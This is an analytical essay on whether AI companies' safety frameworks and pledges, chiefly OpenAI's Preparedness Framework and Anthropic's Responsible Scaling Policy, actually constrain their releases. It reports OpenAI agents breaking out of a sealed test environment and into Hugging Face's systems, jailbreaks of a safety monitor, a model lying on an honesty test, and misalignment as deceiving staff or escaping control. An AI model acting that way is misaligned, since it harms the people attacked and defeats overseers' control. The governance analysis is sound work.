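# Whether AI companies' public safety commitments constrain their later commercial decisions

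## What is an AI safety commitment, and when does it constrain a company?

An AI safety commitment is a statement by an AI company about what it will or won't do to keep its systems from causing serious harm. The companies discussed here develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (including its laboratory DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, and xAI (which Elon Musk founded). All seven have promised governments that they will assess the risks of their models and, in the extreme case, will not build or release a model at all. Such promises matter most when keeping them would hurt the company's business, for instance when a rival releases a model first.

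AI companies give several reasons for making safety commitments. When they made pledges to the US government in July 2023, they described adversarial testing as essential to successful products, public confidence and national security, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). If testing sells products, though, a company will test with or without a promise. In the UK government's press release for a later set of pledges, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Tom Lue of Google DeepMind expected the pledges to help establish best practices among leading developers, and Dan Hendrycks, safety advisor to xAI, saw them as groundwork for domestic regulation. A promise is also good publicity. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, warn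 that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action at a company that changes nothing.

### Who can enforce a commitment

It helps to sort commitments by who, outside the company's management, can make the company keep them. In many cases nobody can.

The weakest kind is a statement of intent, in which a company says what it plans or hopes to do without promising to do it. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the policy again before it had any model in the most dangerous class. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after OpenAI announced that an upcoming model might belong to that class, the company was rewriting the policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). If the new version came too late, OpenAI did not break a promise, because it had only stated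 an expectation.

In a voluntary pledge, a company publicly commits to do or refrain from something, though no law or contract requires it to. For example, Anthropic has made commitments under Safety by Design, a child-protection initiative of the nonprofit Thorn. Its Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices, lists what it does to honor them, such as publishing child-safety testing information with its models.

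A safety framework is a long, voluntary pledge in which a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it then applies. Anthropic published the earliest, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023 and rewrote it in February 2026. Outsiders can check a company's conduct against the text, which is an advantage over a vague promise, but they cannot force the company to follow it.

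Making the promise to a government doesn't add much legal force either. Companies made the 2023 White House pledges to a president's administration, but Wang and colleagues point out that voluntary measures of this sort carry no penalty for noncompliance and often no monitoring.

Charter terms, contracts and statutes are different. They create binding obligations, meaning duties that someone outside management can enforce through a court, a regulator or a formal vote. Anthropic's governance arrangements give a charter example: its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, has the authority to elect directors and over time to choose a majority of the board. For a contract, take the company's terms of service, under which customers own what Claude produces for them and Anthropic keeps their content confidential. A customer can sue over a breach. The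 statute is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which obliges large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework; METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the provision. (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

Anthropic now maintains two documents because of that law. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, from December 2025, is for complying with SB 53 and other regulation, while Anthropic still describes the RSP as its voluntary safety policy. The two cover overlapping risks, so whether a sentence binds the company depends on which document it comes from.

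A binding duty can demand little of a company. For example, the customer's right to own Claude's output is enforceable but does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. A promise never to build a certain kind of model would require a company to give up a great deal, but so far companies have made that promise only in forms that no court has been asked to enforce.

### What the companies promised governments

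Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The list has eight commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust.

For safety, the companies would attack their own models to find dangerous behavior ("red-teaming"), with attention to weapons, hacking, self-replication and bias. They would also work toward sharing what they learned about risks with one another and with governments. For security, they would protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft and reward outsiders who reported flaws. For trust, they would develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, and publish reports on the abilities and limits of significant new models. They would also support research on societal risks and build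 systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Where the original text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model released at the time. Wang and colleagues note that, for the September signatories, the White House changed the point of comparison to each company's own most advanced model. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

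None of the eight items requires a company to withhold a model. The preamble includes a duty to make sure products are safe before they reach the public, but the items define this duty as testing and disclosure. A company could red-team a model, find something alarming, report it and release the model anyway without violating any item.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, go further on this point. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, gives the text. Each company promises to assess the risks of its models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also promises to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain what safeguards will keep the risk below them, and describe what it will do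 if a model reaches one. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

In the paragraphs on accountability, the companies promise to assign staff and resources, report publicly on how they carry out the commitments (except where disclosure would raise risks or disproportionately expose commercial secrets), and explain what part outsiders play, if any. Each had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish a safety framework.

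The refusal to build is the most demanding commitment in either set of pledges, but it takes effect only when a company finds that one of its own models exceeds a limit the company set, with input from trusted outsiders and, "as appropriate", its home government. The companies also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, if they publicly explain why. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led an international report on AI safety, welcomed the pledge in the UK government's press release and said that regulation would obviously have to accompany it.

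### How a safety framework works

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has all three, and in the summer of 2026 the company applied the whole procedure to a model called Astra.

A safety framework begins with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. The levels concern harm on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger of that size, and "Critical" if it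 creates a new one without ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews and approves the threat models behind these levels.

OpenAI then tests the model with automated evaluations, for which it has set indicative scores in advance. It uses a version of the model that almost never refuses, since refusals would hide what the model can do. The Safety Advisory Group can ask for more tests, such as expert attacks or studies by outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in the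 model's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 high-severity flaws that became known more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had disclosed. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results in a Capabilities Report and can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that the evidence is insufficient to decide. Under the framework, the group must judge all the evidence, so a score above the cutoff is not enough by itself. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical level. On 1 September, it said that Astra met that level.

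The required safeguards depend on the model's level. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. Staff write a Safeguards Report that lists how harm could occur, the protection against each possibility, the evidence that the protection works and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. In the company's tests, it refused 91.5 percent of attempts to get around its restrictions, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also added monitors that stop unauthorized actions and initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers.

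The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations about release. "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's participation. The board is above Leadership, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. Outside evaluators may run some of the tests, but below the board, people who work for the company that wants to sell the model make all the decisions on thresholds, findings and safeguards. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) presented Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

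### Compliance and constraint

A company complies with a safety commitment when its conduct matches the text. The commitment constrains the company when it leads the company to act differently from how it would have acted otherwise. One can check compliance by comparing the text with a record of what the company did. Constraint is harder to check because one has to estimate what the same company, in the same market, would have done if it had made no commitment.

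A company can comply with a commitment without being constrained by it. The White House commitments asked companies to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property and to limit access to them. A company that has spent heavily on training a model already has a strong reason to keep it from competitors, so it could fully satisfy that item without changing anything. A compliance score, such as the 53 percent average that Wang and colleagues calculated for sixteen companies, therefore does not measure constraint. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report whether they acted differently than they would have without the commitments.

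A pledge can also constrain a company that later abandons it. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when it rewrote the RSP in February 2026. Suppose its managers had earlier paid for better security because they feared having to pause. The pledge would have constrained them while it was in force, and dropping it would not undo the spending.

A commitment can constrain a company even if the company doesn't fully comply with it. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On a strict reading, that may fall short of what the framework requires, though OpenAI could answer that it had the necessary controls in place by the time it made a definite finding. Either way, the company may have trained less that August than it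 would have without the framework.

To show that a commitment constrained a decision, then, the evidence has to establish four things:

- the text required something costly;
- the people who made the decision knew that it did;
- the company acted accordingly;
- no other cause explains the act.

The Astra case meets the criteria of cost, knowledge and action fairly well. The framework required safeguards during development, which meant delaying a flagship product. OpenAI plainly knew this, since its 7 August announcement cited the framework one day after the company reached its conclusion about the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, and would pause internal activities that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI then held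 back some large training runs, one of them until 28 August.

OpenAI may also have had another reason to slow down. Earlier that summer, its agents in a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. It links a two-week pause in certain training specifically to the aftermath of the break-in. OpenAI had reason to stop and repair its defenses whatever its framework required, so the pause is weak evidence that the framework constrained it. The slowdown of 7 August is better evidence, because it followed directly from test results and a threshold in the framework. An internal record showing that someone at OpenAI wanted to go faster, and did not because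 of the framework, would make that evidence stronger.

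## How much room does the wording of a safety commitment leave?

A safety commitment can constrain a company only if its text rules something out, and people often disagree about whether it does. Critics have accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of breaking their own policies, and each company has answered that its policy, properly read, did not cover what it had done.

### Where the room comes from

The easiest way to leave room in a commitment is to use a term without defining it. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to release a model with High capability once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI gives examples of safeguards and of ways to test them, but it doesn't specify what level of protection is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the new text, calls the standard "super vague".

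A later release suggests how much room the phrase leaves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that testers spent 1,375 hours attacking a monitor that blocks dangerous hacking requests. They found six universal jailbreaks, meaning tricks that worked on every one of a set of forbidden requests. The UK's AI Security Institute built another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that the testers' jailbreaks did not rule out release, since the monitor was one of several layers of protection, and it judged the risk sufficiently minimized. That may have been right, but a more cautious committee could have applied the same words to the same evidence and refused to release the model.

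A company can also define a threshold and then decide for itself whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI decides by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and its Safety Advisory Group also decides unclear cases about whether the framework covers a model. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several safety experts argued that the models appeared to meet the definition of Critical, which would have required a halt. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed but thought OpenAI might avoid that classification because the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack qualified.

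But his doubt concerns only half the definition. The other half, which covers novel attacks, has no severity requirement, and the framework cites previously unknown flaws as an example of what makes an attack novel. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models met the standard.

A company's assessment of itself is hardest to trust when an honest finding would hurt its business. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities, as Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

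Limits on scope can exempt a model from a commitment altogether. OpenAI's framework requires full safeguards for High models "before they are deployed", so a High model needs only security controls during training. The framework covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, but in April 2025 the company released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025).

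xAI had a more precise rule and still found an exception. Its framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher, who draws on the Midas Project's monitoring of AI companies, objects that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when the model acts on its own, as coding agents do.

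Finally, the company can change the text. OpenAI has called its framework "a living document" since the 2023 version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and the company's leadership decides on them, so the people whose choices the framework limits also control its contents. In April 2025 they removed persuasion, such as the use of AI for election propaganda, from the risks that OpenAI must test for before release, and left it to the terms of use and to monitoring after release. One safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that this was reasonable because persuasion is hard to measure in advance. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might drop risks from their policies just as their models came close to posing them.

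Even a promise to keep the text current can be loosely worded. OpenAI promised to "review and potentially update" the framework at least once a year. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers who want stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, complained in September 2026 that the document was 17 months old and out of date, but OpenAI could keep this promise by reviewing the document and changing nothing.

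### What OpenAI may do if a rival goes first

The most disputed addition to OpenAI's rules in April 2025 was a competitor clause, which lets a company relax a safeguard if a rival has gone ahead without it. Under its earlier rules, OpenAI scored each model for risk after taking its safeguards into account. It could release a model only if the score was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing one only if the score was "high" or lower. As OpenAI stated these limits in early 2025, they made no exception for what competitors did.

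OpenAI's old framework already allowed the release of a model with dangerous abilities if safeguards lowered its risk score enough. The new framework therefore changed less on this point than Goldman and Kahn suggested when they presented it as a move from refusing to release anything above medium risk to considering high-risk models. What changed was how OpenAI assessed the safeguards. It used to repeat its capability tests on the model with the safeguards in place, but in 2025 it called that method flawed and replaced it with a judgment about whether the safeguards were good enough.

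The competitor clause applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower its required safeguards in that area if it finds that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledges the change, stays "more protective" than the rival, and shares information to support that claim.

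Goldman and Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one. The clause allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards but not to remove them, and OpenAI can release a Critical model without a rival doing so first if it considers its safeguards sufficient. It did so with Astra in September 2026 and that November with GPT-6 Cyber, a hacking model for vetted customers that NDTV describes in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

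Public acknowledgment is the easiest condition for outsiders to check. The conditions on risk are weaker than they look because they depend on how bad the rival is. A reckless release raises the danger everyone already faces, so OpenAI can more easily call the extra danger from relaxing its own safeguards small. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards ahead of the rival's, but if the rival has almost none, OpenAI needs only slightly more. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summed up the clause as "we may adjust our requirements". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the line foreshadowed a race to the bottom.

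A reasonable argument for the clause is that OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing to help with a cyberattack if anyone can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model. This argument works for misuse by customers, but it is much weaker for a model that escapes its developer's control, since a second uncontrolled model adds to the danger from the first.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. It has its Safety Advisory Group consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models and the protections on them, when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release. The framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this step publicly, so a rival's careless release could lead OpenAI to accept weaker safeguards without announcing it.

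### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it treated as High in cybersecurity. The framework lists several safeguards for models at that level, including "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. These are meant to stop a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, from deceiving staff, sabotaging research or escaping while the company uses it internally.

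OpenAI argued that the requirement did not apply, rather than claiming that its safeguards met that standard. It monitored its own staff's use of the model only after the fact, and conceded in the system card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal risks. In a note, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the "intended meaning" was that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a major cyberattack. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this.

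The Midas Project read the High classification alone as requiring the safeguards. It accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

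OpenAI's condition has a basis in the framework's wording. The framework has a table that lists the harm and the safeguards for each threshold in separate columns. The harm listed for High cyber capability is that this capability, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, could let a model get past OpenAI's monitoring and compromise the company's control of every other risk. OpenAI can argue that it would be odd to require protection against a danger that a model is unable to pose.

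The rest of the document, however, supports the Midas Project's reading. The safeguards column includes a condition about large-scale internal deployment but does not mention autonomy, and the drafters could easily have added a condition about that too. A separate table deals with long-range autonomy and calls for a misalignment report on any model rated High or Critical in any area. If that table already covers autonomous models, the line in the cyber row adds little unless it also applies to models without that autonomy. This second argument is not conclusive, because OpenAI describes the entries in the separate table only as potential responses.

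The appendix on misalignment safeguards is harder for OpenAI to explain. It lists several claims that a company can prove to meet the standard, and one is that the model lacks autonomous capability. Under the framework, then, OpenAI has to demonstrate a lack of autonomy with test results and cannot skip the requirement by assuming it.

OpenAI was not well equipped to give that demonstration. It acknowledges in the system card that it had no "robust evaluations" for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Those substitutes gave mixed results. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, an outside test of multi-stage attacks. But OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing center watched the model produce new findings after tens of hours of work.

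The text therefore supports the Midas Project's reading better, but the disputed clause concerns OpenAI's internal use of the model, so the public release did not breach it. The internal use seems to have been large, since the system card describes a "large-scale monitoring system" for it. OpenAI promised to clarify the wording in a future version, but Not For Private Gain found no new version by September 2026. By then, the Hugging Face attack had made OpenAI's own reading harder to defend, because models that reportedly operated by themselves for days would seem to have long-range autonomy. Johnston asked Nolan where the safeguards were now.

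### Is an "experimental" release a release?

In March 2025, Google faced a dispute about what its safety commitments covered when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model without publishing a safety report. It published a model card, which summarizes a model's tests and limits, in April. Google explained that it would publish a card when the model became generally available.

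Google had signed both the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024. The first call for public reports on significant new models, and the second for a risk assessment before release. Neither makes an exception for experimental versions. An experiment with a small group of testers could fairly count as part of development, but this model was open to the public, and labeling it experimental would not stop anyone from seeking its help with a weapon.

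Google's better defense was that neither set of commitments sets a deadline for reporting on a particular model. If the company tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it to the public, it kept the Seoul promise on assessment even though the model card came late. But until Google published the card, the public had no way of knowing what the tests had found.

A similar question came up in February 2026, when Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. Google's framework requires new evaluations for an update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The update scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that the company had done further ones. A week later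 Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on that model. Even if it had not, the higher score looks like a material increase in performance, so Google would have needed the further evaluations to satisfy its framework.

### Four ways to read a pledge

The principles lawyers use to interpret unclear contracts and statutes can also be applied to a safety pledge, even if no court ever hears the case. The principles do not always give the same result.

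A literal reading, based only on what the words require, supports the case against OpenAI in the Codex dispute because the safeguards column contains no condition about autonomy. The same reading favors Google. Its experimental model was a public release in the ordinary sense, but the commitments set no date for the report, so a late one did not break them.

Reading the commitment by its drafter's intention reverses the Codex verdict, if OpenAI has described that intention accurately. The harm column, which OpenAI wrote in April 2025, gives some support to the company's account. But OpenAI stated that intention explicitly only on the day of the release, when the other reading would have put it in breach. Drafts or emails from 2025 would be much better evidence. A pledge that means whatever its author privately intended is also of little use to anyone else, because they have only the published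 text.

Under the third principle, a pledge means what a reasonable reader would have understood when the company made it. This changes the verdict on Google. People who hear that a company will report on its new models' abilities and limits expect to read the report when they start using a model, and a report published weeks later is much less useful to them. OpenAI does somewhat better than under the literal reading, because a careful reader would notice that the harm column links the danger to autonomy. But that reader would still expect OpenAI to show that the model lacked autonomy.

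The last principle resolves doubts about a text against whoever wrote it. Courts apply it to insurance policies, for example, because the insurer chooses the words and the customer cannot negotiate them. OpenAI wrote its framework alone and has said the wording at issue in the Codex dispute was ambiguous, so the principle would decide that dispute against the company. It would also limit the competitor clause, because OpenAI would have to keep its own safeguards if it was doubtful whether a rival's were "comparable". Google has stronger grounds to object, since governments were involved in both pledges it signed and it did not write them alone.

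If safety commitments are read strictly, companies may respond by promising less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Not For Private Gain describes it as a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework and notes, among other things, that under it OpenAI only "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. The difference is real but easy to exaggerate, because the Preparedness Framework promises outside testing only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it, and "when available and feasible".

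A voluntary pledge is probably best interpreted as a reasonable reader would understand it. A company makes its pledge in public so that people will believe it, and it can fairly be held to what they were likely to believe. The literal text is still evidence of that, and so is any explanation the company gave before the dispute.

### The case for leaving room

The best argument for flexible wording is that threats and tests change faster than policies. OpenAI introduced a test of attacks on simulated networks in April 2025, the same month as its framework. It reworked its hacking challenges in July and added new network scenarios in August, November and the following February. If the framework had named the tests used in April 2025, it would have committed the company to outdated ones within months.

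Safeguards can also become outdated. The framework lists containment, such as keeping a model in a sealed test environment, among the ways to show that a misaligned model cannot do harm. The Hugging Face attack began when models broke out of such an environment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concluded that the company should not rely on containment alone, and reported that it now monitored all internal uses of its frontier models that involved tools. If the framework had required containment and no other safeguard, OpenAI could have complied fully and still lost control of its models.

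Flexible wording also lets a company do more than the text demands. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive proof that it was. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026, while OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, its new monitoring already added about 20 percent to computing costs. But exact numbers can become targets. After the dispute over its coding model, xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a MASK score of 49 percent, one point inside the limit.

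Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, makes a related case for laws such as SB 53 that leave the content of safety frameworks to the companies, because policymakers cannot define the best standards while the technology is changing so quickly. Gallagher agrees that policymakers should not write the technical standards, but does not think the companies should either. In US financial accounting, an expert nonprofit writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. A similar body could revise AI standards as often as the science required, without leaving each company to revise its own.

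The argument that AI changes quickly supports keeping tests and safeguards flexible, but it does little to justify the wording that caused the disputes over Codex and Gemini. Without knowing what threats would emerge, OpenAI could have stated in April 2025 whether the misalignment safeguards depended on a model's autonomy, and Google could have announced before March 2025 that it would not publish reports for experimental models.

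## Why did Anthropic drop its pledge to pause?

OpenAI, Google and xAI defended disputed releases by arguing about what their policies meant. Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, which left less room for interpretation. It removed that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

### The pledge of 2023

Anthropic (2023) based the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a scale loosely modeled on the US government's safety levels for work with dangerous biological materials. Each level set the safeguards required for a given degree of dangerous ability. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, for example with biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate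 itself without human help.

The company committed to pause training, delay releases, or both whenever its ability to build models outran its ability to meet the safety requirements for them. It would test for warning signs every time it quadrupled a model's effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods), and also every three months. If a test gave a warning and the safeguards for the next level were not ready, Anthropic had to pause training and examine the model. What it did next depended on what it found:

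- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic could write a new one, update the policy and resume training.
- If the model was close to the next level, training stayed paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights, and senior executives would decide whether to delete them.
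- If a model already on the market turned out to be more capable than Anthropic had thought, the company would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter within a year or two. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy and said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally.

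The exception was narrow. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions if, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. The company would consult governments first and make its case publicly where possible. The exception did not cover ordinary competitors, and Anthropic even refused to judge its models' danger relative to other companies' models, because a rival's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable.

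### How the pledge weakened before 2026

The main promise remained in the next few revisions. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2 (2025), the last before the rewrite, repeated the sentence.

But version 2.0 also widened the exception so that a commercial rival could trigger it. It had previously required something like a rogue state. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organization GovAI, traces the change to a footnote. The footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to invest significantly in making the case for regulation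 to the US government.

Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy too. In 2024 it extended the testing interval from three months to six, because quarterly testing had left its staff too little time to improve the tests. It also replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was well short of a threshold. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before training a model at the level below. Two months later it first activated ASL-3 safeguards. Under the 2023 policy, it would have had to define tests for ASL-4 by then, but it had left the higher levels largely undefined.

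In the same month, Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger from these models came from large numbers of people getting around the safeguards, and that a few employees stealing the weights would hardly affect that danger.

### What replaced the pledge in version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no general commitment to pause when safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic now promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. It defines such models as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

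If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

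These promises do not cover a race in which even one close competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic thought this situation likely enough to prepare for, and it is the one in which a pause would hurt the company most. The promises also do not apply to a model that could help make a new biological weapon but could not speed up AI research enough to count as highly capable. For such models, Anthropic separately plans to keep protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 safeguards. Williams and Freund consider it unclear whether the company would pause if it could not do so.

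The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, it recommends that the industry protect the weights of the more dangerous models against theft by states, which is roughly Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organization RAND. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them, but under the new policy it starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

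Two kinds of document are meant to make up for the loss of the pledge. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, such as finding more ways around the company's own safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty program do. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments" but promises to grade its progress in public. It says it will try not to make a goal easier just because it failed to reach it.

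Risk Reports are a firmer obligation, though still a voluntary one. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish an assessment of the risks from its public models and from some that it uses only internally, and explain whether and why the benefits justify those risks. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk, but the company can still go ahead with that model.

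### The policy since February 2026

Anthropic soon reached some of its new goals. By 2 April 2026, according to its log of changes to the policy, it had launched its planned "moonshot" security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. It replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for running them. The new goals are a better test, because launching a project shows only that work has begun, not that security has improved.

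Version 3.1, released the same day, stated explicitly that Anthropic could still pause when the policy did not require it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, has fuller wording, stating that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases to make its models safer. This wording allows Anthropic never to pause, but it would make it awkward for the company to claim that its policy prevented it from pausing.

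The more important revisions concern the definition of a highly capable model, because the promises to delay depend on it. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Anthropic specified that it would not count a case in which AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors kept the overall pace of progress steady or slowing, because it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway acceleration. AI could therefore take over a large part of the company's research without triggering any promise to delay.

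Other changes strengthened outside review. Since 29 April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic began requiring public notice of each redaction. But it reduced the minimum circulation of the unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to 200 employees, because some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely.

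### The reasons Anthropic gave

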